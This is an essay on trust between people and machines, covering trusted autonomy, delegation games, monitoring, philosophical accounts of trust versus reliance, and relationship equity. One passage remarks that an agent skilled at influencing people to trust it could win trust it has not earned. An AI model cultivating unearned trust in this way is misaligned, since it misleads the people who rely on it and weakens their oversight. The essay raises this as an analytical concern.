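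Delegation also varies in how much it leaves to the trustee. The operator can tell her colleague to set the pump to 40 and leave it there, or to keep the batch from spoiling however he likes. Castelfranchi and Falcone warn against giving too much freedom to a trustee who can't plan. But they also list the problems caused by too little trust, including rules so detailed that the trustee can't use his own intelligence or what he sees on the spot. If the liquid thickens while the operator is away, a colleague told to leave the pump at 40 can't adjust it to stop the level from falling.

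They apply the same reasoning to evidence. An operator who studies her colleague for a month before lending him the pump for an hour may form an accurate opinion of him, but the opinion isn't worth a month of effort. She should stop gathering evidence when the likely improvement in her decision no longer justifies the time and effort.

### The origin of "trusted autonomy"

In *Trusted autonomy*, Huhns and Buell (2002) introduced the term for agents on the internet. They argued that agents were the right building blocks for trustworthy systems, at a time when automated planners were already scheduling combat missions. According to Abbass and colleagues, Huhns and Buell thought trust required agents to understand each other's workings in general terms, manage their dealings with each other, and be open about their ethics.

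Huhns and Buell saw a tension between autonomy and cooperation, because an agent that keeps its commitments gives up some of its freedom. They argued that such an agent can still be autonomous, because it used its freedom when it made those commitments.

Abbass and colleagues objected that this account covered only internet agents and assumed that a computer could calculate trust. They also rejected the idea that dealing with others limits an agent's autonomy, arguing that agents in a social system interact to improve the whole. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they too went on to treat the freedom to accept or refuse a commitment as much of what makes an agent autonomous.

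### The definitions of Abbass and colleagues

In a paper that appeared online in December 2015, Abbass and colleagues aimed to define trusted autonomy for any combination of people and machines. They started by defining trust as "a social contract between two agents". The trustor delegates a task and accepts the risk that the trustee may be untrustworthy. The trustee takes on the task and promises, openly or implicitly, to deserve the trust, a promise that is absent from the definition of Mayer and colleagues.

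Abbass and colleagues define autonomy as an agent's freedom to make decisions according to its own internal laws and values. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". This freedom is subject to the environment. For example, a self-driving car's autonomy is useless if someone drives the car into the sea. However, an agent may sometimes act in spite of its environment.

They next define responsible autonomy, which arises when one agent consciously delegates a task to another that is known to be capable of it and is free to accept or reject it. Both agents are responsible for the result. The operator has to make sure her colleague can run the pump, and he has to tell her what he can and can't do. If he has never worked with solvent and doesn't tell her, he shares the blame for the spoiled batch.

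Trusted autonomy combines these ideas. It is an interaction between self-governing agents in which one willingly delegates a task that makes it vulnerable to another, and the other willingly accepts the task and performs it autonomously. Each clause excludes something:

- Both parties must govern themselves, so a float valve that simply rises and falls with the liquid can't be a trustee.
- The trustor must be willing, which excludes an operator whose manager orders her to hand over the pump.
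- The task must make her vulnerable. Handing over a tank of rinsing water with a reliable cut-out doesn't count.
- The trustee must accept willingly. This excludes threats, and also weak delegation, in which he doesn't know that anyone is counting on him. Acceptance can be implicit, as when several people push a car together without discussing who does what.
- He must perform the task autonomously, so it isn't enough for him to turn the valve while she calls out each setting.

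Abbass and colleagues take the word "vulnerable" from Mayer and colleagues, whom they cite for the idea that a trustor accepts vulnerability voluntarily. They use the word differently in their two main versions of the definition. The version above requires willingness, as the 1995 model did, while the formal version describes an agent that "willingly becomes vulnerable by delegating a task". Mayer and colleagues would call that risk taking, a result of trust. An operator who would gladly lend her colleague the pump but has no reason to today meets the 1995 definition of trust but not the formal definition of trusted autonomy.

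Other engineers have adapted the word "trust". Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define it as a state in which an agent "willingly and securely" becomes vulnerable after considering the trustee's characteristics. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, liken willingness to be vulnerable to willingness to accept risk. The comparison makes it easier to connect trust with the risk tables NASA and the military already use, but it loses Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trusting someone and merely taking a chance.

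The formal version is also weak because it lets an agent delegate to itself, which Abbass and colleagues allowed in order to include trust in oneself. An operator who runs the pump by hand is also exposed to her own mistakes, so almost any risky action a person freely takes would count as trusted autonomy. The version that requires two parties is more useful.

They describe the agreement between the parties as a contract with two parts. The first sets out how much the trustor is delegating, including any limits on passing the work to someone else, and the second covers the trustee's ability and willingness. The limits matter because a trustee can do a job well and still overstep, which *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) calls "delegation regret". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives more weight to the first part. Its definition of delegation includes a transfer of authority, responsibility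 and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and ways to establish trust, but it does not list freedom to refuse.

### Both parties as trustors

The 2015 paper already noted that a trustee often has to trust the trustor. If the operator's colleague suspects she is giving him the pump so that he will take the blame for a bad batch, he may refuse it or accept it warily. Abbass and colleagues recommended treating this as two separate relationships, in which she trusts him with her batch and he trusts her with his time and effort.

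Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) wrote in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* that both parties are autonomous in the fullest form of trusted autonomy, so each must first trust itself and then trust the other. This means the machine must trust the person, just as the person must trust the machine. They also thought researchers had been wrong to work out what trust means between people and then look for the parts that fit machines. That approach is enough if the aim is to get people to accept a machine, but it offers little guidance on how a machine should judge whom to trust.

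A pump controller that trusted itself appropriately would have a good estimate of which liquids it could handle. If it also trusted its operator appropriately, it would usually follow her settings but would query a rate of 400 if she had never typed more than 60. For both, the controller needs records of its own performance and hers, and a rule for using them, but it doesn't need feelings.

The book was a project of Australia's defence establishment, which paid to make it free to read. In the foreword, the country's chief defence scientist asks why robots aren't more common and suggests lack of trust as one possible reason. Researchers who start from that question may be tempted to look for ways of raising trust, whether or not the machines deserve it. In the 2015 paper, Abbass and colleagues asked whether an agent could be clever enough to influence others to trust it. They presented this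 as a goal for designers, but an agent with that skill could also win trust it had not earned.

### The delegation game

Abbass and colleagues also present trust as a two-player game. The first number in each cell is the trustor's payoff and the second is the trustee's.

| | Trustee honours the trust | Trustee betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor delegates | *G*, *Z* | −*R*, *W* |
| Trustor does not delegate | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

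*G* is positive, so the trustor gains if the trustee honours her trust, and *W* is greater than *Z*, so the trustee gains more by betraying it. In an earlier version, with *G* between 0 and 1, both players received *G* if the trustee honoured the trust, while betrayal gave the trustor −1 and the trustee 1. The trustor's temptation to delegate was therefore *G* and the trustee's temptation to betray was 1 − *G*, so increasing one always reduced the other. In the revised game, the temptations are *G* and *W* − *Z*, which a researcher can change separately.

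The operator learns more about her colleague when the second temptation is stronger. She has good evidence that he is trustworthy if he misses a cup final to watch the pump, but little if he had nothing better to do.

Castelfranchi and Falcone had already objected to games of this kind. They argued that delegation gives the trustee an opportunity to do harm, but not necessarily a motive. Her colleague may welcome the chance to show what he can do, in which case *Z* is greater than *W* and he has no reason to betray her. She still needs to trust him, because he might fail through lack of skill, a possibility the game leaves out.

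It also gives the trustee no way to decline the task. He can only honour the trust or betray it, even though Abbass and colleagues make the freedom to decline part of their definition.

#### When the game is a dilemma

Abbass and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when *G* + *Z* > *W*. This condition is stricter than it needs to be to ensure that the players are jointly better off when trust is honoured than when it is betrayed. Honoured trust is worth *G* + *Z* to the pair and betrayal is worth *W* − *R*, where *R* is the size of a loss and therefore positive, so *G* + *Z* > *W* − *R* is enough.

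Suppose the operator gains 10 if her colleague looks after the pump and loses 40 if he sneaks off. He gains 5 by doing the job and 20 by sneaking off. Together they gain 15 if he does the job and lose 20 if he sneaks off, so betrayal is bad for the pair. But by the published condition this isn't a dilemma, because their joint gain of 15 is less than the 20 he gains by sneaking off.

The stricter condition is equivalent to *G* > *W* − *Z*, meaning that the trustor's gain is greater than the trustee's temptation. When it holds, she could promise him a bonus big enough to keep him honest and still come out ahead. In the example the bonus would have to be at least 15, and she has only 10 to gain. The condition is therefore a useful test of whether the trustor can afford such a bonus, though Abbass and colleagues don't give this reason for it.

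#### When delegation pays

The game has no probabilities, so it can't tell the operator when to delegate. Let *p* be the chance that her colleague succeeds, whether the danger is that he will neglect the pump or that he will mishandle it. If she delegates, she gains *pG* − (1 − *p*)*R* on average. As under Deutsch's definition of trust, delegation pays when

*p* > *R*/(*G* + *R*).

Castelfranchi and Falcone state much the same rule in words. They don't accept Deutsch's restriction of trust to cases where the possible loss is greater than the gain, because small everyday risks also require some trust. They treat trust as a matter of degree and only the decision to delegate as all or nothing.

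With *G* = 10 and *R* = 40, the threshold is 0.8. If her colleague's chance of success is 0.7, the operator's expected gain from delegating is 7 and her expected loss is 12, so she loses 5 a batch on average. If he persuaded her that his chance was 0.85, she would hand over the pump and take that average loss.

An average may not be the right guide when failure would be a disaster. Under the formula, a high enough chance of success always justifies delegating, however large the possible loss. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage, above which a trustor won't delegate however likely success is. If an overflow could kill someone, an operator with such a limit keeps control of the pump even when her colleague succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000. Many people behave this way, but the limit can lead to bad decisions if they forget that they might cause the same disaster themselves.

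### Whether checking replaces trust

Suppose the operator can check the tank partway through a batch. The check costs her 2 and catches three quarters of failures early enough to prevent any loss. Her colleague still succeeds in 70% of batches, which is worth 7 per batch on average. Failures now get past her in 7.5% of batches, which reduces the average loss per batch from 12 to 3. Delegation therefore gains her 7 − 2 − 3 = 2 per batch, whereas without the check it lost her 5.

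If the check costs *c* and catches a share *q* of failures, delegation with checking pays when

*pG* − *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*R* > 0.

With these numbers, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The operator should run the pump herself if her colleague's chance of success, *p*, is below 0.6, delegate and check if it is between 0.6 and about 0.93, and delegate without checking if it is higher, because failures are then too rare to make the check worthwhile.

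Between 0.6 and 0.8, she would not delegate without the check. Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable that doesn't depend on monitoring, so in their terms the check replaces some of the trust she lacks. It can't replace all of it, because a quarter of failures still get through and she loses 40 on each. A free check that caught every failure would remove her vulnerability, and the arrangement would then no longer be trusted autonomy as Abbass and colleagues define it.

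Castelfranchi and Falcone deny that contracts and surveillance replace trust. They distinguish internal trust, in the trustee's own abilities and motives, from external trust, in the circumstances. When the circumstances are safe, the operator can delegate to someone in whom she has less internal trust. The dispute is partly about words, because everyone agrees that a good check lets her delegate to a weaker colleague. But their version usefully draws attention to the check, which she must also trust.

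That trust may be misplaced. In experiments by Parasuraman and his co-workers, people with other tasks to do missed failures in highly reliable automation. If the operator is busy and her check catches only half of the failures, delegation at 0.7 loses her 1 a batch. She might not notice for weeks, because the evidence is in the failures she misses.

Checking can also affect how the trustee performs. Castelfranchi and Falcone list interference and conflict among the drawbacks of too many controls. If her colleague resents the checks and his chance of success drops from 0.7 to 0.6, her gain of 2 disappears. An automatic controller won't resent being checked, so checking it often doesn't carry this risk.

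Hobbs and colleagues point out that spacecraft need autonomy when they are too far away for people on Earth to communicate with them in time to decide what to do. A lander, for example, has to descend by itself. People can't check its decisions in time, so they have to test and certify the system before the mission. Even those checks are incomplete, because engineers can't fully reproduce the conditions of space on the ground.

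A machine may also help people check it. Israelsen and Ahmed review "assurances", properties or behaviours of a machine that raise or lower a user's trust. A pump controller could report that a liquid was thicker than any in its records. They argue that designers should judge an assurance by whether people then use the machine appropriately. By that standard, the warning about thick liquid is useful only if it gets the operator to take over the pump. In one study cited in the review, feedback on a system's performance tended to increase users' reported trust, but their behaviour did not match.

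### A right to refuse for machines built to obey

People buy a pump controller to do what they want, so requiring that it be free to refuse seems odd. In a 2012 report that Abbass and colleagues quote in the 2018 book, the US Defense Science Board said that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that designers build limits into the software. Israelsen and Ahmed likewise treat an agent as a subordinate. It can choose how to do a task but has hardly any freedom to choose its goals, because it must meet what they call the user's intent frame, meaning the user's goals, plans, constraints and values.

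The machine could still have a limited right to refuse. One chapter of the 2018 book touches on "rebellion", in which a machine declines a goal someone gives it. In their introduction, Abbass and colleagues call this an important requirement for trust when the machine knows the goal would violate a critical condition, such as the law. A controller that refuses to pump solvent into a tank with an open drain is easier to trust than one that obeys.

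The benefit of allowing refusal can be large even when no law is at stake. Suppose that out of 100 batches the operator's colleague would succeed with 70 and fail with 30, and that he can recognise 20 of the bad ones in advance. If he has to take them all, she ends up 500 behind. If he can refuse the 20, he succeeds with 70 of the 80 he accepts (87.5%), and she ends up 300 ahead, assuming she breaks even on the batches he turns down. The same arithmetic applies to a controller that can detect when a job is beyond its abilities.

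The right to refuse a task does not keep out cheats. A colleague who plans to sneak off gains 20 by accepting the pump and nothing by declining it, so he accepts. The right helps the operator only if the trustee knows his limits and is honest about them.

It is harder to say whether a machine's refusal is its own, since an autonomous agent is supposed to follow its own internal laws and values. If a rule written by an engineer counts as the machine's own law, an ordinary safety interlock exercises a little autonomy when it blocks a pump. If it doesn't count, perhaps no machine has ever been autonomous, and the definition applies only to people. Abbass and colleagues offer a way to avoid this problem by requiring, at minimum, that a trustee can evaluate a task, accept it, and communicate its ability to do it. Engineers can test for these abilities without deciding whether the machine has free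 will, although Abbass and colleagues insist that trust and autonomy both require free will.

In another chapter of the book, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu present a proof that an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a fully informed, rational observer. The result depends on the proof's formal assumptions, including what counts as creative. They conclude that engineers need to build legal and ethical limits into such machines. This fits the idea of integrity in the 1995 model, which required the trustee's principles to be acceptable to the trustor. The operator wants a controller that refuses for reasons she would accept, not because it has found a more interesting task.

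A trustee also needs to know the reason for a task before it can judge when to refuse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) contrasts an order, which may leave an agent without the reasons it needs to judge exceptions, with an open problem, which leaves choices to the agent. A controller told only to "keep the level below 60" can't tell whether to let the level reach 62 to save a batch, unless the operator adds that the seal leaks above 60. The paper also cites a 2011 study by Colquitt and Rodell in which supervisors' explanations predicted how much employees later trusted them, even after accounting for earlier trust. That evidence concerns employees, who can resent an unexplained order, whereas a controller may need the reason only to do the job properly.

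## The dispute over whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

Unlike a pump controller, an employee can resent an unexplained order. Many philosophers think a similar difference decides whether anyone can trust a controller. On their view, a plant operator can trust her colleague with the pump but can only rely on the machine, however well it works. Whether she can trust the machine affects whom she can blame for a spoiled batch and what it would take to put things right.

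### Betrayal and disappointment

The modern debate began in 1986 with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier, a moral philosopher, thought her profession had said strangely little about trust. She gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he slept in, they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they depended on his habits, not on his good will towards them.

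Weak delegation, as Castelfranchi and Falcone call it, puts the operator in the same position as the neighbours. If her colleague doesn't glance at the tank as he usually does, she has no grounds for complaint against him unless he had promised to look.

People can also go on relying on someone they no longer trust. Baier describes a local shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They trust him only if they also think he wants them not to be harmed. Baier first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of good will.

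Baier compares trusting to leaving something one values in another person's care and giving that person some discretion over how to look after it. The trusted person needs more than good will. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple may mean well, but he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him.

Later philosophers kept the link with betrayal but disagreed about what makes betrayal possible. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for his professionalism without expecting good will. Karen Jones added in 1996 that people who trust someone expect her to be moved by the thought that they are counting on her. According to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by 2012 Jones was describing a trustworthy person as one who treats other people's reliance on her as a reason to do what they rely on her to do.

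Katherine Hawley defined trust in terms of commitment rather than motive. According to the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, to trust someone is to believe they have a commitment and rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. This explains why the operator neither trusts nor distrusts the kettle to run the pump, since the operator doesn't believe the kettle has a commitment to do so.

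A colleague can fit one of these accounts but not another. Suppose he dislikes the operator but stays at the pump because she is counting on him. He lacks good will, but he is responsive in Jones's later sense. If he stays just because his name is on the rota, and would do so no matter who was counting on him, only Hawley's account fits.

### The argument against trusting machines

None of these writers was mainly concerned with machines, but their accounts suggest an argument:

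1. To trust a party is to rely on it in a way that leaves one open to betrayal by it.
2. A party can betray someone only if it can have good will towards her, treat her reliance as a reason, or make a commitment to her.
3. A machine can do none of these things.
4. Therefore nobody can trust a machine.

The first premise is ambiguous. It could mean that the trustor really is open to betrayal, or only that she believes she is. Lewandowsky and his co-authors told some participants that another operator was running the pump, when a controller was running it. On the first reading, these participants were not trusting anyone and could not have discovered this by introspection, which is hard to accept if trust is an attitude. On the second reading, they trusted a machine by mistake.

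The second reading is more plausible, but it supports the weaker conclusion that trust in a machine always rests on a mistake. Tallant argues in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* that people really do trust inanimate objects, and that this is a problem for the standard view.

### Whether a machine could betray anyone

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends the third premise. Ryan lists five components of trust between people: confidence in the trustee, belief in its competence, vulnerability, possible betrayal, and a suitable motive. He argues that AI can meet the first three but not the fourth, because only a full moral agent can betray someone, or the fifth, because AI feels nothing towards the trustor and no one can properly hold it responsible.

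The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. The owner, whose wife needs to get to hospital, tells the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. Tavani says the owner would feel let down but could not fairly accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice.

Ryan recognises that AI can be trusted under some theorists' definition of trust, a prediction that the trustee will perform, but he argues that this kind of prediction is only reliance. An employer who treats women well because he fears a lawsuit is predictable, but his staff have no reason to think him trustworthy. Former enemies can also trust each other enough to sign a peace treaty even when their records give reason to expect that they will break it.

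These are good reasons to separate trust from prediction, but they also make the conclusion depend mostly on Ryan's definition of trust. The disagreement is over whether a pump controller would need feelings to be trusted, since everyone can agree that it has none.

Requiring a trusted party to have feelings seems too strict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones wrote in 1996 that people can trust only things with wills, but she counted firms and government bodies among them. A firm doesn't feel guilty about missing a delivery. Jones also wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which rules out machinery in general but leaves room for an artificial agent.

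Abbass and colleagues instead require the machine to understand what trust is. If it does not, a person who relies on it merely has confidence in its performance. Mayer and colleagues, following Luhmann, use "confidence" differently, to mean the state of someone who never considers that things might go wrong. An operator who has studied a controller's faults can therefore have confidence in it only in Abbass and colleagues' sense. Abbass and colleagues call their distinction a guiding principle and accept that other researchers may treat such cases as forms of trust.

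#### Agents that make promises

An old pump controller makes no promises, but an agent built on a language model can tell the operator that it will watch the tank. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and language-model agents do a much wider range of work. His objection about feelings doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do, but Jones's and Hawley's conditions look easier for these agents to meet.

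Suppose the operator tells such an agent that she is going to lunch and is counting on it to warn her if the level rises. The agent says it will. While she is away, another department asks it to write an urgent report. A researcher could run this test 100 times with the request and the promise, and 100 times with only a standing instruction to monitor the tank. If the agent abandoned the tank 30 times without the promise and 5 times with it, being relied on would have changed its behavior.

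A supplier could train an agent to behave this way, and Ryan would call the result a programmed response. But parents also train children to keep their promises, so training can't be the whole objection. The agent's lack of continuity is a bigger problem. If the supplier replaces the model during lunch and the new one has no record of the conversation, it would be odd to say the new model broke its word. A colleague is still bound by a promise he has forgotten, and others can hold him accountable for it later.

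A further test is therapeutic trust, which *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) describes. Parents may lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, because they hope their trust will make him more responsible. Giving a conventional controller a tank that is harder to control for this reason would be pointless. If an agent became more careful because people had trusted it with more, and not just because it had more practice, the comparison with a person would be much stronger.

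### Trust without a trustee that can answer back

Nguyen rejects the assumption that people can trust only agents. He describes a form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person relies on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker on firm ground trusts it in this way, and her mind is on other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she still has to rely on the ground, but she no longer trusts it and tests each step.

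The same change can happen at the pump. In her first week with a controller, the operator looks at the gauge every two minutes. By the third month she is generally disposed not to ask whether the level is right. She still checks now and then, and Nguyen allows for this because a disposition can be stronger or weaker. His account therefore fits the practice of measuring trust by how rarely people monitor a machine.

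Nguyen accepts that talk of betrayal is a sign of trust, but he thinks objects can prompt it too. Climbers react to a bad rope with something sharper than disappointment, and earthquake survivors write that they no longer trust the ground. He argues that this is because people use trust to make outside things part of their own agency. When the rope fails, the climber feels as she would if her hands or memory had failed her.

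Nguyen doesn't claim that anyone can morally criticise a rope, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. Baier's trustor, once betrayed, has a complaint against someone, while Nguyen's climber is shocked that the rope failed. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, and he reports that philosophers who work on trust find phrases like "betrayed by the ground" bizarre.

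Mayer and colleagues would call much of what Nguyen describes confidence rather than trust. But Baier is closer to Nguyen, comparing trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted. Coliva (2025) goes further in *Hinge trust*, arguing that the most basic form of trust comes before a person can form justified beliefs, and that its objects include artefacts and the person's own senses.

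Nguyen's account captures something real about working with machines, without requiring anyone to imagine that a controller has a mind. It also shows why this kind of trust is dangerous, since an operator who has stopped asking whether the level is right is the most likely to miss an overflow.

### Trust in the people behind the machine

Another way to keep the link between trust and betrayal is to say that people who say they trust a machine really trust its makers. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg suggests that a person who feels betrayed by a phone is angry with the manufacturer. Abbass and colleagues similarly say that when a machine fails, people regard its producer as untrustworthy. Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust", in which users rely on the technology and trust its supplier.

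Trust and reliance do not always go together. Duenser and Douglas point out that someone may dislike a company's values and still think its product works. An operator might use a controller every day while suspecting that its supplier would hide a fault from her.

Nguyen gives the opposite case, in which a climber has complete faith in a rope's manufacturer but needs to know whether her own rope is still sound after years of use. He adds that the people who build machine-learning systems often don't understand how they work, so users' trust in such a system can't just be trust in its builders' knowledge. A good maker therefore isn't enough to make reliance sensible. But the maker is still part of the relationship, because a company that can't explain its controller can still test it and tell customers what the tests found.

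This view faces a difficulty because most makers are companies. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If Hawley was right, moving the operator's trust from the controller to its supplier doesn't restore the contrast the argument began with. The operator could still trust the engineer who signed the test report.

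### Trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) apply Hawley's idea of commitment to AI. On their account, a person trusts an AI model to keep a contract, explicit or implied, if she perceives it as able to do so and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Trust also requires that she perceive a risk. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can actually keep it.

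Overall accuracy may be the wrong thing for the contract to specify. Jacovi and colleagues describe a classifier that is right half the time, like a coin toss, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal. A pump controller might succeed with every thin liquid and fail with every thick one. If half the batches are thick, its overall success rate is too low to be useful to the operator. But if the controller is labeled "thin liquids only", she can use it for the other half and succeed every time.

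Under one definition, trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, a researcher measures a person's trust, changes the model's real capability, and measures her trust again. Suppose an operator's trust in a controller is 0.9, and the controller succeeds nine times in ten. An engineer then degrades it to six in ten. If her trust falls to 0.6, the controller's capability caused it. If her trust stays at 0.9 however long she works with the controller, something else caused it, such as an attractive display.

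The researcher has to wait long enough between measurements. If trust closes about a tenth of the gap with each batch, as in the simple equation for the milk plant, it will still be 0.78 after five batches. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that less than half of her trust was warranted, when all of it was.

Jacovi and colleagues say that other researchers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but the example shows that warranted and calibrated trust are different. Before the engineer's change, the trust of an operator impressed only by the screen was perfectly calibrated by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted. It adds that trust isn't appropriate just because someone believes a machine will keep a contract, since that belief may have nothing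 to do with what the machine can do.

Although Jacovi and colleagues accept that AI has no real intent, they call this attitude trust rather than reliance on the grounds that people attribute intentions to AI. This reason is weaker than the rest of their proposal. On their account, two operators could see the same record, expect the same results and press the same switch, yet only the one who thought of the controller as having intentions would trust it. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating AI systems as having intentions can also hide the responsibility of the people who build them. The contract doesn't require anyone to attribute intentions to AI, because Jacovi and colleagues place the obligation on the developer, who can make a commitment in Hawley's sense.

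### How people react to people and machines

Psychologists can test whether people treat machines as possible betrayers by looking for betrayal aversion, the reluctance to take a risk on another person that one would take on chance. Bohnet's participants showed it by demanding better odds from another player than from a lottery.

That reluctance could push people towards machines. Suppose the operator gains 10 from a good batch and loses 40 from a bad one, so delegating is worthwhile only if the probability of a good batch is above 0.8. If, like Bohnet's participants, she requires a probability about 15% higher to rely on a person, her threshold for her colleague is 0.92. She turns him down when his probability is 0.9 and hands the pump to a controller whose probability is 0.85. Her average gain is then 2.5 a batch, compared with 5 if she had chosen her colleague.

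Dvorak and colleagues' trust game suggests the opposite, since people were less willing to trust a partner whose decisions came from ChatGPT. But that partner was still a person who received the money, so participants may have been reacting to her delegating a decision they thought she should make herself. A cleaner test would add a third version to Bohnet's design, in which a machine chooses and no person gains from its choice. If people demanded the same probability of a good outcome from the machine as from the lottery, they would be treating the machine as something that can fail but not betray them.

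People seem to use the word "trust" in much the same way for humans and machines. Abbass and colleagues describe a study in which Jian and co-workers collected words related to trust and distrust and asked participants to rate how close they were. The ratings suggested that people's idea of trust was the same for human partners and machines.

Neither kind of result could settle what trust is. A man whose friend secretly cheats him has been betrayed, even though he feels nothing. A woman who kicks her broken car feels something very like betrayal, even though the car has done her no wrong. Experiments can show when people have such feelings and whether the feelings change what they delegate, but not whether the feelings are justified, which is what Baier and Ryan are arguing about. The results matter more for Nguyen's claim that people do have an attitude towards objects that goes beyond reliance.

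### Who answers for failure, and what repair means

Ryan thinks the practical danger of calling AI trustworthy is that it lets companies avoid responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for everything a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that companies choose to release such machines and must make sure they are safe, and that manufacturers of self-driving cars have acknowledged responsibility. He thinks it would be good if this responsibility made companies slower to release products.

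He is right about the companies, but his conclusion would hold even if machines could be trustees. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistakes even though the employee is a full moral agent. Similarly, if philosophers agreed that an autonomous agent could break a promise, its supplier could still be liable to the plant for the spoiled batch.

A contract like the one Jacovi and colleagues propose would help divide the responsibility. If the label says "thin liquids only" and the operator pumps syrup, she has misused the controller. If the controller fails with water, the supplier owes an explanation. If there was no label, the supplier left her to guess what the controller could handle. On Nguyen's view, the plant's managers may also be responsible if they gave her so many other tasks that she had to stop watching.

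If the operator only relies on the controller, repair means replacing the worn part and testing the result. An apology on its screen adds nothing unless it includes useful information, such as which batches to check. To regain trust in Nguyen's sense, she has to work with the repaired controller until she stops questioning whether the level is right, though the plant may prefer that she keep questioning it.

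Repairing trust between people involves more than restored performance. Joshua Kelsall, who has revised Hawley's account, argues that if trust were a form of reliance, it could not explain how people reconcile after a betrayal. The operator might forgive her colleague for leaving the pump, and believe he means to keep his word in future, weeks before she has another batch to give him. If a supplier hid a fault, she could reasonably want an admission and compensation as well as a working controller.

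## Trust in both directions in human-machine teams, since 2018

By the late 2010s, engineers were building machines that adjusted to their users, suggested changes of plan and sometimes acted without waiting for an order. Researchers began to describe people and these machines as teams, and to study how each side comes to trust the other.

### Why calibration became too narrow

In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) define a human-AI team as at least one person and one autonomous machine that need each other's abilities to reach a shared goal and that respond to each other over more than one exchange. They point out that most models of trust in machines are designed to explain reliance. A team also needs trust so that its members can share what they know and adapt to each other.

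In a team, an operator may need to know more about a machine than its success rate. Suppose an AI agent controls every pump in a plant, and slows the operator's because a tank in the next building is about to overflow. She can't see that tank, only that her batch is running late. Even if she knows that the agent succeeds with 90 batches in 100, she can't tell whether slowing her pump was a fault. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the Air Force, describes how people may distrust an AI system even when it performs well, because it acts on more information than they have and its goals no longer seem to match theirs.

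Even when the operator's trust is perfectly calibrated, it may not help her decide whether to use the controller. If she and the controller would each spoil the same 20 batches in 100, she loses 20 either way. In other cases, she should rely on a controller that performs worse than she does. Suppose she would succeed with 95 batches in 100 and the controller with 90, and each spoiled batch costs $100. Using the controller then costs the plant an extra $500 per 100 batches, but if the time it frees lets her prevent a $2,000 leak elsewhere, the plant is $1,500 better off. The National Academies committee makes both points, citing conflicting evidence on whether calibration improves performance.

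### Relationship equity

A success rate also leaves out much of the history between two parties. To describe that history, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) proposed relationship equity in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*. They define it as an emotional resource that predicts the goodwill between the parties, and compare it to a bank balance that helpful acts raise and harmful acts lower. A lapse should do less damage when the balance is high. An operator whose controller has warned her of a dozen real problems may forgive a false alarm that would have made her distrust it in its first week.

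The idea draws on John Gottman's research on couples, which tracked the running total of positive minus negative expressions as each couple talked. Couples who kept a surplus of positive expressions did better in the short and long term. Later studies found that the ratio of positive to negative behaviour also predicted how well teams performed. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers understand little about how a robot affects these exchanges.

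They suggest measuring relationship equity as the area under the line that plots this running total. Let *x*ᵢ be +1 if the *i*th act builds goodwill and −1 if it damages it. The running total *B* and the area *E* after *n* acts are then

*B*ₙ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ and *E*ₙ = *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ.

Suppose the controller helps the operator four times and fails her once. If the failure comes last, the running total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, and the area is 13. If it comes first, the total goes −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the area is 5, although the final total is 3 in both cases. The area gives early acts more weight because they count towards every later total. This fits the evidence that people remain wary of a system that was unreliable when they first used it. But the area gives the latest failure the least weight, whereas trust in the milk plant fell as soon as a pump failed. The running total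 and the area are therefore different theories of goodwill, and an experiment that varied only the order of successes and failures could help choose between them.

### Goodwill compared with social capital

De Visser and colleagues call relationship equity somewhat similar to social capital. The closest match is relational social capital, but that includes norms, obligations and identification as well as trust, while relationship equity is a single balance. If an operator dislikes a colleague who owes her a favour, one number can't represent both the obligation and the low goodwill between them.

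Relationship equity also belongs to a pair, so it leaves out the gossip among third parties that made Coleman's diamond merchants careful. Neither of two colleagues owns the understanding between them, but de Visser and colleagues want the robot to have access to a record of the balance of relationship equity, which a supplier could delete or copy to a new controller. If the supplier replaced the controller overnight, the new one might start with a year's history of an operator who had never worked with it.

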